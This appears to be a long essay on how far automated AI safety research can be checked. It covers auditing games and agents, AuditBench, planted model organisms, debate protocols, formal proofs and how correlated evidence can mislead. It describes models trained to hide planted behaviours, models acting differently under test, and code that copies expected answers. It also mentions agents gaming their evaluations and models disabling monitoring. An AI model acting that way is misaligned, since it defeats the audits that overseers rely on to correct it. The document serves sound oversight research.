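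The proposal also responds to another philosopher, Inkeri Koskinen, who argues that scientists can depend on results they have not replicated because they can hold one another responsible, and that people can't trust AI this way because nobody can hold it responsible. Defenders of discretion accept that people will have to depend on judges they don't fully understand, but deny that a judge must be a moral agent. They think it is enough that people can identify and correct the judge's errors and that its behaviour is not arbitrary.

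The proposal is right that error rates have limits. Sensitivity and specificity make sense only once someone has decided which work is sound, and there was no such agreement on the five disputed answers in the Thai examination. But checking whether a judge meets the conditions for discretion still requires much of the same verification. People can learn whether a judge handles unusual cases predictably only by testing it on unusual cases, and they can't correct a mistake they haven't found. A judge can also be predictable and wrong. Even the proposal's defenders accept that a model that behaves differently when it detects a test fails the third condition, because it hides the errors people would need to correct. They also leave open how to measure discretion.

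One could test a judge by giving it cases the rubric doesn't cover and checking whether it reports the gap. On the disputed bar examination answers, a judge with good discretion would have reported that the rules could be read in two ways and marked each answer under both readings.

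## Can hard-to-check questions be made checkable?

Researchers can measure a judge's error rates only on work whose correct verdict they already know, and for many of the questions that matter most in safety research, nobody knows the correct verdict. They can change the question instead of improving the judge. They can build a case whose answer they know, or borrow one from finished research. They can split a question into parts small enough to check, or state it so exactly that a program can check the answer. If none of that works, they can train an AI on questions they can check and hope that the skill carries over to the ones they can't.

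### Planting the answer

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. When Marks and colleagues ran one with human auditors in 2025, three of the four teams found the flaw, a hidden objective. But there are few expert auditors, and they can't play the same game again once they know the answer. AI agents can replay it as often as researchers like, because each run can start with no memory of earlier ones.

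Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three such agents. The first investigated the model from the human game and found its hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the team ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the figure to 42 per cent. That figure may be too high, because Anthropic had also used the game while developing the agent. The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had specified, and in 88 per cent of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations with a model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify them.

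A handful of planted flaws can't show which auditing tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 flawed models from one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. These models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the team made two versions of each, trained in different ways not to disclose it, for a total of 56.

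An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and listed ten guesses about its behaviour. An AI classifier counted the attempt as a success if any of the ten was right. With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second AI model to write many fragments of text. The flawed model continued these outside the usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal its behaviour. Tools for reading a model's internals helped less.

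How the models were trained affected the agent's success rate at least as much as which tools it used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents. It succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. In that group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

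Agents also failed to use evidence they had. One model wrote code that passed tests by copying in the expected answers. A tool that reads the model's internals showed the auditing agent that the model was representing the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right hypothesis. Leike's principle that checking is easier than doing is therefore only partly reassuring here, because an auditor also has to come up with the right hypothesis.

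The scoring was generous in that the agent knew each model had a planted behaviour and could make ten guesses. Because every model had one, the success rates measure sensitivity but not how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor five versions of Claude. Three had a planted flaw that they had not been trained to hide, and two were sound. An auditing agent first generated about 2,100 conversations. Using the agent's reports and transcripts, the auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32.

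The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three flawed models. The agent had almost always flagged the incriminating conversations correctly, but the averages obscured them because even the sound models misbehaved in other ways. The auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A developer who saw only the summary would have approved the other two flawed models.

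Detection rates like these determine how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 51.3 per cent of flaws, a model that passes still has a 5.1 per cent chance of being flawed. If it finds 22.2 per cent, the chance is 8.0 per cent, only slightly below the 10 per cent before the audit. The figure that applies depends on which kind of planted flaw is more like a real one.

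### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Researchers plant a flaw in a model with a short course of training on a narrow subject, which may make it easier to find than a natural flaw that arises as a by-product of ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) argues this using 33 models trained this way, built on seven base models. Comparing a model's internal activity before and after the narrow training can reveal its subject. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit than models whose flaws developed more diffusely.

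Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined "model organisms" (models with a planted behaviour) that other teams had released, and found that the training had damaged many of them. One group of 80 models had learned hidden rules for deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. Their conversation quality was 85.7 per cent of the original model's, and they scored 46.7 per cent on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Some had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no" and gave no reasons when asked, so an auditor had less evidence to examine. When the team retrained the models on the same rules with a different method, most of the damage disappeared.

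The damage affects how good an auditing tool appears to be. The logit lens, for example, is a tool that translates a model's intermediate computations into words. In a second group of 19 models with planted behaviours, it revealed the behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Two of these models showed their planted behaviour equally often, about 71 per cent of the time, but one was so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The tool picked up words related to the behaviour more often in the less damaged model, so someone who tested it only on the other would have underrated it.

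Since the two effects work in opposite directions, researchers can't simply adjust all results on planted flaws the same way. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models that showed the same behaviour equally often and found that the training method still strongly affected how easily tools could detect it. Mixing the flawed examples into a model's wider training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise, seemed to make the behaviour harder to detect, although there was a counterexample.

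Wang and colleagues recommend testing each planted model for general knowledge, conversation quality and naturalness, as well as for the planted behaviour. They also suggest blending its weights, or parameters, with those of the original model:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights

At q = 1 the flaw and any damage are at full strength, and at q = 0 both are gone. Researchers can look for a value in between that keeps the behaviour and removes most of the damage. Such a value makes the planted model more like the original. They would need natural examples for comparison to tell whether it also makes the model more like one that acquired the flaw naturally.

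In a pilot study for *Automating ML for Science* (2026), research agents gamed their evaluation in five runs without anyone planting the misbehaviour. Auditing models from three companies reviewed those runs and reliably detected the conspicuous cases. All three auditors also judged each of 40 runs from the main study to be clean, but they could all have missed the same subtle kind of misbehaviour. Natural cases avoid the doubts about planting, but the collection contains only misbehaviour that somebody had already noticed.

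### Borrowing answers from finished research

Bowkis and colleagues propose two other sources of known answers, one of which is research that people completed after a model's training data ends. Researchers can describe an experiment to the model, ask it to predict the result, and compare the prediction with what happened. They can also give it the notes, code and meeting records of a half-finished project and see whether it continues the work as well as the human team did. Kirgis and colleagues ran a small test of this kind when they gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The test exposed failures of judgement that benchmark scores had not revealed.

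Prediction tests need a sensible baseline. If 70 per cent of the studies in a test reported that their method worked, a model could score 70 per cent by predicting success every time. Another model that scores 75 per cent on 200 studies may be no better, because its margin of error is about six points. Researchers could make the test more balanced by including abandoned projects, but few of these are published, so they would have to get the records from the people who abandoned them.

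The supply of unseen results also shrinks whenever a developer trains a new model on more recent data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with older training data, which have many more results left unseen. This allows a larger test, but it tests a model that nobody intends to rely on.

The other source is a difference in expertise. Researchers choose questions that a specialist can answer reliably and a non-specialist can't, then give non-specialists some form of help in judging an AI's work, using the specialist's answer as ground truth. If the help brings the non-specialists' verdicts closer to the specialist's, it may also help specialists judge work that is beyond them. Researchers can use the same design to test ways of organising people and agents into teams, by measuring how often each arrangement reproduces a result known to be correct.

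The design works only in subjects where specialists are right. Chemistry or software might qualify, but choosing between safety proposals would not, given how little the TASTE researchers agreed with each other. Somebody then has to decide whether a method that helps a novice in chemistry would help an expert in AI safety. One important difference is that a novice lacks knowledge that other people have and could in principle look it up, while experts may make mistakes about a future model that nobody yet knows how to correct.

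### Breaking the question up

Scalable oversight methods help people judge work they could not judge unaided. The best-developed of these is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. One AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and they narrow their disagreement until it depends on a point small enough for a person to settle.

Someone defending the claim that a certain model will not disable its own monitoring when it works as a coding agent might point out that it never did so in 3,000 tests where it had the chance. A critic replies that the model could have recognised that it was being tested. The defender answers that the model never mentioned being tested, and the critic names one transcript in which it did. A person can then check who is right by reading that transcript instead of all 3,000.

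Most experiments on debate have used questions with known answers and a judge who lacks some of the information. Michael and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge debates about a story they had not read. The judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without it. For AI judges weaker than the debaters, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent.

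Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weaker AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate again beat a single adviser. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, it clearly helped only when the debaters could read something that the judge couldn't, and results on other tasks, such as mathematics, were mixed. Safety research is more like those other tasks, because the people judging it can usually see all the files but have trouble understanding what they mean. Debaters can't settle how far an experiment generalises by quoting from the files, as they could with a dispute about a story.

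#### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate also has a theoretical weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split a claim into parts so that one part is false but neither side can tell which. The standard example is a large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, but finding its factors could take too long. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that some range does but can't say which, and so loses.

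Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
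3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The two then split that subclaim in the same way.
5. When the subclaims are small enough, a person settles the last one.

The prover earns points if it correctly says whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low, in proportion to the size of the error, and the estimator loses the same number. Suppose the last subclaim is that a transcript contains no sign that the model recognised it was being tested. The estimator gives this a probability of 0.6, and the prover says that is too low. If a person reads the transcript and finds no sign, the prover gains 0.4. If the person finds one, the prover loses 0.6. Smaller rewards in the earlier rounds discourage the estimator from giving inconsistent probabilities.

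Suppose a checksum shows that someone has tampered with the monitoring record, but neither AI can find where. The prover divides the record into ten stretches and claims that each is intact. The estimator gives each stretch a 90 per cent chance of being intact. The prover can only pick a stretch at random and say that 90 per cent is too low. If a person could settle the matter at once, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, so on average it would no longer gain anything by hiding the flaw.

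Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. An honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computing power comparable to the prover's, even if the argument is obfuscated.

A suitable argument has to be stable, which means that small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

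probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where a lower ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. An argument that fails if any one of its ten steps fails has a ρ of 10.

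Less stable arguments take more computation to debate. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is (1/ρ)^(d + 1), where d is the number of rounds of splitting. With three rounds, that is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the ten-step argument. A smaller reward is meaningful only if the estimator is more precise, and the bound on the estimator's computation grows with the square of the required precision. Other things being equal, the ten-step argument needs about 1,500 times as much computation as the drug argument. The bound also grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

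This is awkward for safety claims, which often require ruling out every known danger. If the only available argument is unstable, the prover loses even when its claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the rules provide no way to distinguish a true but unstable argument from a false one. Leike accepted a similar tradeoff when he proposed discarding whatever people can't evaluate.

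#### From a debate to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI research agent that a company trains through debate and uses internally. It rests on four claims: that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest once in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. Researchers can check the first claim fairly directly. Supporting the second requires results like those on prover-estimator debate and evidence that training reaches the strategies the theory describes. The third requires continued training while the agent is in use. The fourth rules out any use in which a single mistake would be disastrous.

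Even an honest debater might do something its developers don't want. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules, say only true things, and still reveal information it should have kept private. A safety case that establishes honesty would not rule this out.

Bowkis and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the small questions may not be easy. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each question at the bottom of the debate clearly and correctly. But one of those questions might be how relevant an experiment on a planted model is to the next generation of models, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the original question. They allow that splitting a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but say that nobody yet knows how often this is true in alignment research.

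In the monitoring example, a person can settle whether a transcript mentions a test. Such checks don't settle what the other 2,999 transcripts show about the model's behaviour in real use, and more splitting would only produce further questions about individual transcripts. Someone would also have to combine the answers, which is hard when the same mistake could affect several of them.

### Stating the question as a theorem

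A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof thousands of lines long, leaving nothing to a reader's judgement, if the author writes it in a language the checker can read. The most widely used of these languages is Lean. A proof that passes is valid, however many failed attempts came before it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, only some of which have been through such a check. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs and, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems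 solved by its unreleased model*, promised to add more. The company acknowledged that proofs without a Lean version might contain errors.

The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras from the 1940s. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts usually take months or years to review results this important. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings.

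Because the model tried 4,000 problems, even a low error rate could leave many false proofs among those without a Lean version. Suppose it correctly solved 300 problems and wrote convincing but false proofs for 2 per cent of the other 3,700. Then 74 of its 374 proofs, or about one in five, would be false. A Lean check would remove all 74 without anyone having to read them. Human referees would have to find them one at a time, in a batch larger than most of them have ever faced.

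Checking a proof doesn't show that the formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean's standard library, for example, dividing any number by zero gives zero, a convention that makes many proofs simpler. Suppose a developer defines a model's incident rate as incidents divided by hours of use, then proves that the rate is below one in a million. The theorem is true of a model nobody has used, because zero divided by zero counts as zero. The checker would accept the proof, and only a person who read the definition and thought about unused models would notice the problem. That person should also check that the author has not added an axiom that assumes the conclusion.

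In established mathematics, this kind of reading is usually manageable because the statement is much shorter than the proof, and mathematicians have long agreed on what a famous conjecture means. No such agreement exists yet for a new theory. An earlier version of the paper on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors later found and corrected the error. A proof checker should have rejected the faulty proof, but it could not have shown which definition of stability captured the idea they wanted.

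Safety claims about a model's behaviour are even further from a usable formal statement. To prove that a model will not disable its monitoring, someone would need to describe mathematically every situation in which the model might work and everything that counts as disabling. It is more promising to try to prove a narrower claim, such as that the software around the model rejects any command to change the monitoring files, whatever the model does. That proof could be complete, but people would still have to judge whether the model could interfere in another way, such as by persuading an employee to change the files.

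### Training on what can be checked

Some questions can't be planted, borrowed, split or formalised. For these, developers may have to rely on generalisation from related tasks that they can grade. Bowkis and colleagues call the task that can be graded the training proxy and the task that developers care about the true task. In one of their examples, the proxy is predicting the results of alignment experiments, and the true task is predicting whether a model will secretly work against its developers once it is in use.

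The plan assumes that skill at the proxy correlates with skill at the true task, that this link holds when the AI moves from training to real use, and that the AI keeps performing well after that move. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two assumptions because developers can keep training the model on data from its real use. They have no similar remedy for the first.

Testing the first assumption directly is circular. To learn whether the skill carried over, researchers would have to grade the AI's work on the true task. If they could do that reliably, they could have trained the AI on that task and would not have needed the proxy. The April weak-to-strong experiment avoided this problem only because the team had the correct labels to compare with the strong model's answers. Without those labels, the team could have reported that the strong model disagreed with its teacher, but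 not which of them was right.

One proposed solution is a theory of generalisation good enough to predict which skills carry over. The April agents developed two methods on chat data that both worked on maths, though only one worked on coding. The team found a plausible reason afterwards, but a useful theory would have predicted the failure from the models and the data alone.

Researchers can test such a theory by treating questions with known answers as if they were unanswered. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training agents on different proxies, then comparing the agents' performance on research that people completed after the agents' training data ends. A theory that correctly ranked the proxies in advance, across many fields, would deserve some trust. But these tests would not show that the theory holds for tasks nobody can grade, which is where it is needed. To apply it to those tasks,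 researchers would want to know why a skill carries over to them from gradable tasks, for example by finding that a model uses the same internal process on both. Bowkis and colleagues name learning theory and the study of models' internals as possible sources of an explanation.

The other option is to get better at grading the true task, perhaps through debate. Even then, a proxy could save a great deal of work. Suppose a debate takes a person three hours to judge and training needs 100,000 graded examples. Grading them all by debate would take 300,000 hours. Training on an easily graded proxy and using debate to grade only 300 examples of the true task would take 900 hours of judging.

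Those 300 grades are reliable only if the debates behind them are. If the debate judges share a blind spot with the proxy's designers, the AI's answers will look right to both groups, and the check will seem to confirm a skill that the AI does not have. Researchers can look for shared blind spots by including examples with flaws they planted. They would then have to ask, as with *AuditBench*, whether the planted flaws resemble those that arise on their own.

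## How much checking is enough to act on a result?

People have to act on research before they can be certain of it, and how sure they need to be depends on what they will do with the result. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The claim about the drug should require much stronger evidence, because a mistake there could kill someone.

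Evidence never makes a scientific claim completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. The philosopher Rudner argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be, and that scientists therefore can't avoid moral judgements in their work. He thought it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction before they set it off, and whether they had consciously asked themselves how sure they needed to be.

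How much checking an automated researcher's finding needs depends on how it will be used. Suppose an agent reports that a training method makes a model less likely to flatter its users. A colleague who uses the report to choose the next experiment risks wasting a few hours, but a developer who cites it as a reason to release a model to millions of people risks much more.

### Which mistake is worse?

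Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, a term from Carl Hempel. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the idea to animal studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Researchers compare cancer rates in exposed and unexposed animals and count a difference only if it reaches a set threshold of statistical significance. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. To reduce both kinds of error, researchers need a better test, such as one with more animals.

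Scientific convention mostly guards against false alarms, but in a safety test, missing a real danger is usually the worse mistake. Suppose a new model misbehaves in 3 per cent of cases and the old one in 1 per cent. A test with 200 cases for each model would typically find about six incidents for the new model and two for the old, which is not a statistically significant difference. A report of "no significant increase" would be accurate, but readers would not learn that the rate had tripled.

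Douglas also argues that scientists take inductive risks before they accept a conclusion, when they choose a method, decide which data are sound and interpret the results. An automated researcher makes many such choices, such as which transcripts to exclude and how serious a false statement must be to count as deception. Each choice makes either a false alarm or a missed danger more likely. People who see only the final figure don't know how the agent balanced these two risks, and they may never have told it how to balance them.

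Other philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, denied that scientists should have to weigh the consequences of error. On one version of this view, scientists report how probable a claim is and leave the decision to whoever uses it. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 per cent has still accepted the claim that the probability is 90 per cent. Douglas adds that people who use the science can't weigh risks that scientists took at earlier stages and never mentioned.

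The division of labour still seems worth attempting in safety research. An overall safety assessment is a probability, and a company, a regulator and a member of the public can each weigh it against their own view of how bad a mistake would be. But they can do so properly only if the assessors also disclose the main choices behind the figure and how much different choices would change it.

### When the odds are good enough

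A simple rule makes the principle precise. Suppose that acting on an unsound result causes a loss of A, that failing to act on a sound one causes a loss of W, and that the result has a probability p of being sound. The expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × A, and the expected loss from waiting is p × W. Acting is therefore better when

p / (1 − p) > A / W

Acting on a result is justified when the odds that it is sound exceed the loss from wrongly acting divided by the loss from wrongly waiting. If the two losses are equal, any confidence above 50 per cent is enough. If wrongly acting is 99 times as bad as wrongly waiting, acting requires more than 99 per cent confidence, and if it is 9,999 times as bad, more than 99.99 per cent.

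Waiting does harm too, and someone who counted only the harm from wrongly acting would never act on any result. A safe model helps nobody until it is released, and a sound safety technique that nobody adopts leaves models more dangerous than they need to be.

The ratio also depends on whose losses count. Suppose that wrongly releasing a model would do 9,900 times as much harm as wrongly delaying it, and that the developer would suffer all the harm from a delay but only a hundredth of the harm from a bad release. The developer's own ratio is then 99, so it would release the model at 99 per cent confidence, although the public would want about 99.99 per cent. They could therefore disagree about the release even if they agreed about the evidence.

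### What repeated checks are worth

The judge in the earlier example accepts 90 per cent of sound papers and 20 per cent of unsound ones. A sound paper is therefore 4.5 times as likely to pass (0.9/0.2), and each independent pass multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 4.5. Starting from even odds, one pass gives odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent, and four give about 410 to 1, or 99.8 per cent. A loss ratio of 99 calls for four passes, because three give odds of about 91 to 1, just short of the 99 to 1 needed.

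Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the checks share a flaw that lets everything pass. Four passes then give odds of

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9⁴) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁴) = 0.690 / 0.101 ≈ 6.8

or 87 per cent. The table shows how confidence changes with the number of passes.

| Passes in a row | Independent checks | 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% |
| 2 | 95% | 86% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 88% |
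| 4 | 99.8% | 87% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 81% |

If the checks might have a flaw that lets every paper through, confidence that a paper is sound never gets near 99 per cent, and it starts to fall after three passes. Even a sound paper has only a 35 per cent chance of passing ten working checks, so ten passes in a row are some evidence that the checks have the flaw.

Adding a different kind of check raises confidence much more. If a paper has passed the four checks above and then passes two others that have the same error rates but not the flaw, confidence rises to 99.3 per cent. Researchers can also test the judge on papers with planted errors. If it rejects even one, it can't have a flaw that lets everything pass, and the original 99.8 per cent applies again. In practice, a shared flaw will usually be narrower. A set of judges might overlook only missing control experiments, for example,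 and researchers would have to plant that type of error to detect the flaw.

These figures all assume that, before checking, a paper is as likely to be sound as not. If only one paper in twenty were sound, four independent passes would raise a paper's chance of being sound to only 96 per cent.

The rule can also help decide whether to run another check. Suppose the loss ratio is 99 and a result has passed three independent checks, so that confidence is 98.9 per cent. Waiting then has an expected loss of 0.99 W, where W is the loss from wrongly waiting. If the developer runs a fourth check and acts only on a pass, the expected loss falls to 0.31 W. The fourth check is worth running if its expense and the loss from the delay it causes total less than about two-thirds of W.

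### How sound papers can support a false verdict

The research itself can also contain a shared flaw, as in the earlier example of ten reassuring papers that depend on one assumption. In Bowkis and colleagues' version, the papers are evidence that the next model is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. All ten may depend on the persona selection model, a theory of how AI agents behave, being correct.

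Some invented figures illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the chance of scheming was 20 per cent before anyone wrote the papers. A model that isn't scheming produces a reassuring result in 90 per cent of experiments, and a scheming one does so in 45 per cent. If the ten papers are independent, they reduce the estimated risk to about 1 in 4,100. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would produce reassuring results as often as one that isn't scheming. The estimated risk is then about 1 in 41, a hundred times higher. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 1 in 41.

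The error comes from treating the papers' uncertainties as unrelated. Bowkis and colleagues trace the links between these uncertainties to the agents, the reviewers and the research process. Copies of one agent share weights and training data, and agents trained with the same reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers also share biases, and research projects reuse assumptions, methods and concepts from one another.

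Some of these links are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internals. Comparing the papers two at a time would miss others. Suppose that three papers each have a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, and that for some hidden reason either exactly one or all three must be wrong. Any two of them look independent, because knowing that one is wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is. But the chance that all three are wrong is 25 per cent, twice what it would be if they were fully independent.

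The links between papers can also change suddenly. Many papers might assume that a model won't manipulate its own training, because current models can't. If the next model can, the assumption fails in all of those papers at once, and anyone who treated them as separate evidence will have been far too confident.

The standard is stricter still when each assessment relies on earlier ones. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues analyse, each generation of agents helps to assess the next, so an assessor has to estimate both whether the next agent is safe and whether people will be able to judge its research. If each of ten successive assessments has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 90 per cent. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would require each assessment to be 99.9 per cent likely to be right. This calculation treats the assessments as independent,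 although a mistake in one would probably make later mistakes more likely.

### Mapping the evidence or condensing it

Bowkis and colleagues suggest Bayesian belief networks as one remedy. Bloomfield and Rushby have proposed using these in safety engineering to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. A belief network is a diagram of claims joined by arrows, with probabilities that show how strongly each claim depends on the claims with arrows leading to it. In the example of the ten papers, the shared theory would be a separate claim with arrows to all ten. Anyone who lowered the theory's probability could then see how the verdict changed.

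The diagram can include only dependencies that somebody has thought of, its probabilities are often judgements, and keeping it up to date takes a lot of work. One researcher who discussed the paper online had built prototypes of a simpler tool for tracking agents' research. Each project had a stated hypothesis, a one-click script to repeat the work, and a record of the assumptions and data it shared with other projects. If three projects used the same faulty dataset, all three would lose their support. The researcher had not yet found a version useful enough to replace an ordinary way of working with agents.

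The opposite approach is to use less evidence. A few decisive experiments would be easier to combine than thousands of papers, but if an agent picks the most important papers, people have to trust its judgement. Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose compactification, in which an agent would periodically carry out a small number of new studies designed to capture the findings of the whole body of research. A second agent would see only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would give a higher score, and people could check the new studies closely because there would be few of them.

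This score measures how well the new studies represent the old ones. If all the old papers relied on a false theory, new studies that reproduced their conclusions perfectly would still get full marks. Compactification would make a shared error easier for a person to notice, because there is less to read, but the score would not reveal it.

Researchers can also test how well agents combine correlated evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking agents to forecast related events whose outcomes researchers already know. State results in a national election would suit this test, because an error in the polls tends to affect many states in the same direction, and a forecaster who treats the fifty states as separate contests will be much too confident. Bowkis and colleagues also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to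 find them with AI help. This would show which kinds of error survive different kinds of review.

### Discounting the evidence and questioning the frame

Some readers of the paper doubted that people would be so easily misled. One argued that even if reviewers can't tell which AI papers are poor, they will know that many are, and will trust AI research less. Millions of AI papers might then shift their opinions only as much as thousands of human papers would. On this view, the main harm from unreliable research is lost productivity. People would stay close to their original views, so those who disagreed at the start would still disagree.

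Careful people generally discount evidence from a source they don't trust, but they have to apply the discount to the whole body of work. Suppose a reviewer is so sceptical that each reassuring paper multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.1. If the reviewer treats the papers as independent, 100 of them still raise the odds almost 14,000-fold. When agents can produce papers at almost no cost, a modest discount on each one gives little protection.

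Another reader thought the paper had missed a deeper problem with how researchers frame the question. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts priced bundles of loans using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Each calculation was reasonable within that frame, but the combined result was disastrously wrong once house prices fell. Testing on held-out data would probably not have helped, because that data would have come from the same period.

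The reader's other example was aviation in the 1980s and 1990s. Aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot did what its specification required. Engineers had measured reliability in many ways but had not asked whether meeting the specification was the right definition of safety. Outside researchers who studied how people work with machines introduced ideas such as mode confusion, in which pilots misunderstand what the automation is doing.

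Bowkis and colleagues touch on this problem when they say that judging whether a body of research is broad enough is hard to supervise. But none of the follow-up projects they propose is mainly about finding a mistaken frame, and most of their discussion is about combining results to assess one model after another.

In the odds calculation, a mistaken frame is a shared flaw to which nobody has assigned a probability. Assessors can't list such flaws, but they can look at how often unforeseen flaws spoiled earlier work. In the April experiment on weak teachers, for instance, the researchers predicted none of the shortcuts their agents found. A record like that would make it hard to justify putting the probability of an unforeseen flaw much below 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, no number of similar checks could raise confidence from even odds to 99 per cent. People from other fields can also look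 for a mistaken frame directly, as they eventually did in aviation.

A reader who tests physical machines such as robots thought that part of the problem was more manageable. Engineers in that field measure coverage, which is how fully their tests exercise the situations that matter, and search for kinds of situation they have left out. This replaces one broad judgement about whether a system behaves well with many narrower measurements. The reader accepted that coverage does not solve the problem of correlated evidence, and that it helps least when a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

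### How the FDA matches checking to stakes

Drug regulation offers a detailed scheme for deciding how much checking AI evidence needs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, set it out in a 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The draft covers AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not models that companies use only to discover drugs. It draws on the FDA's experience with more than 500 submissions involving AI since 2016.

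The draft has seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's role and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible enough for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

The risk in the third step depends on how much the AI evidence contributes to the answer compared with other evidence (model influence) and how bad the outcome would be if the answer were wrong (decision consequence).

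In one of the FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed under observation in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The decision would depend on the model alone, so the model's influence is high. A mistake could leave someone without treatment during a dangerous reaction, so the consequence is also high. Together, these make the overall risk high.

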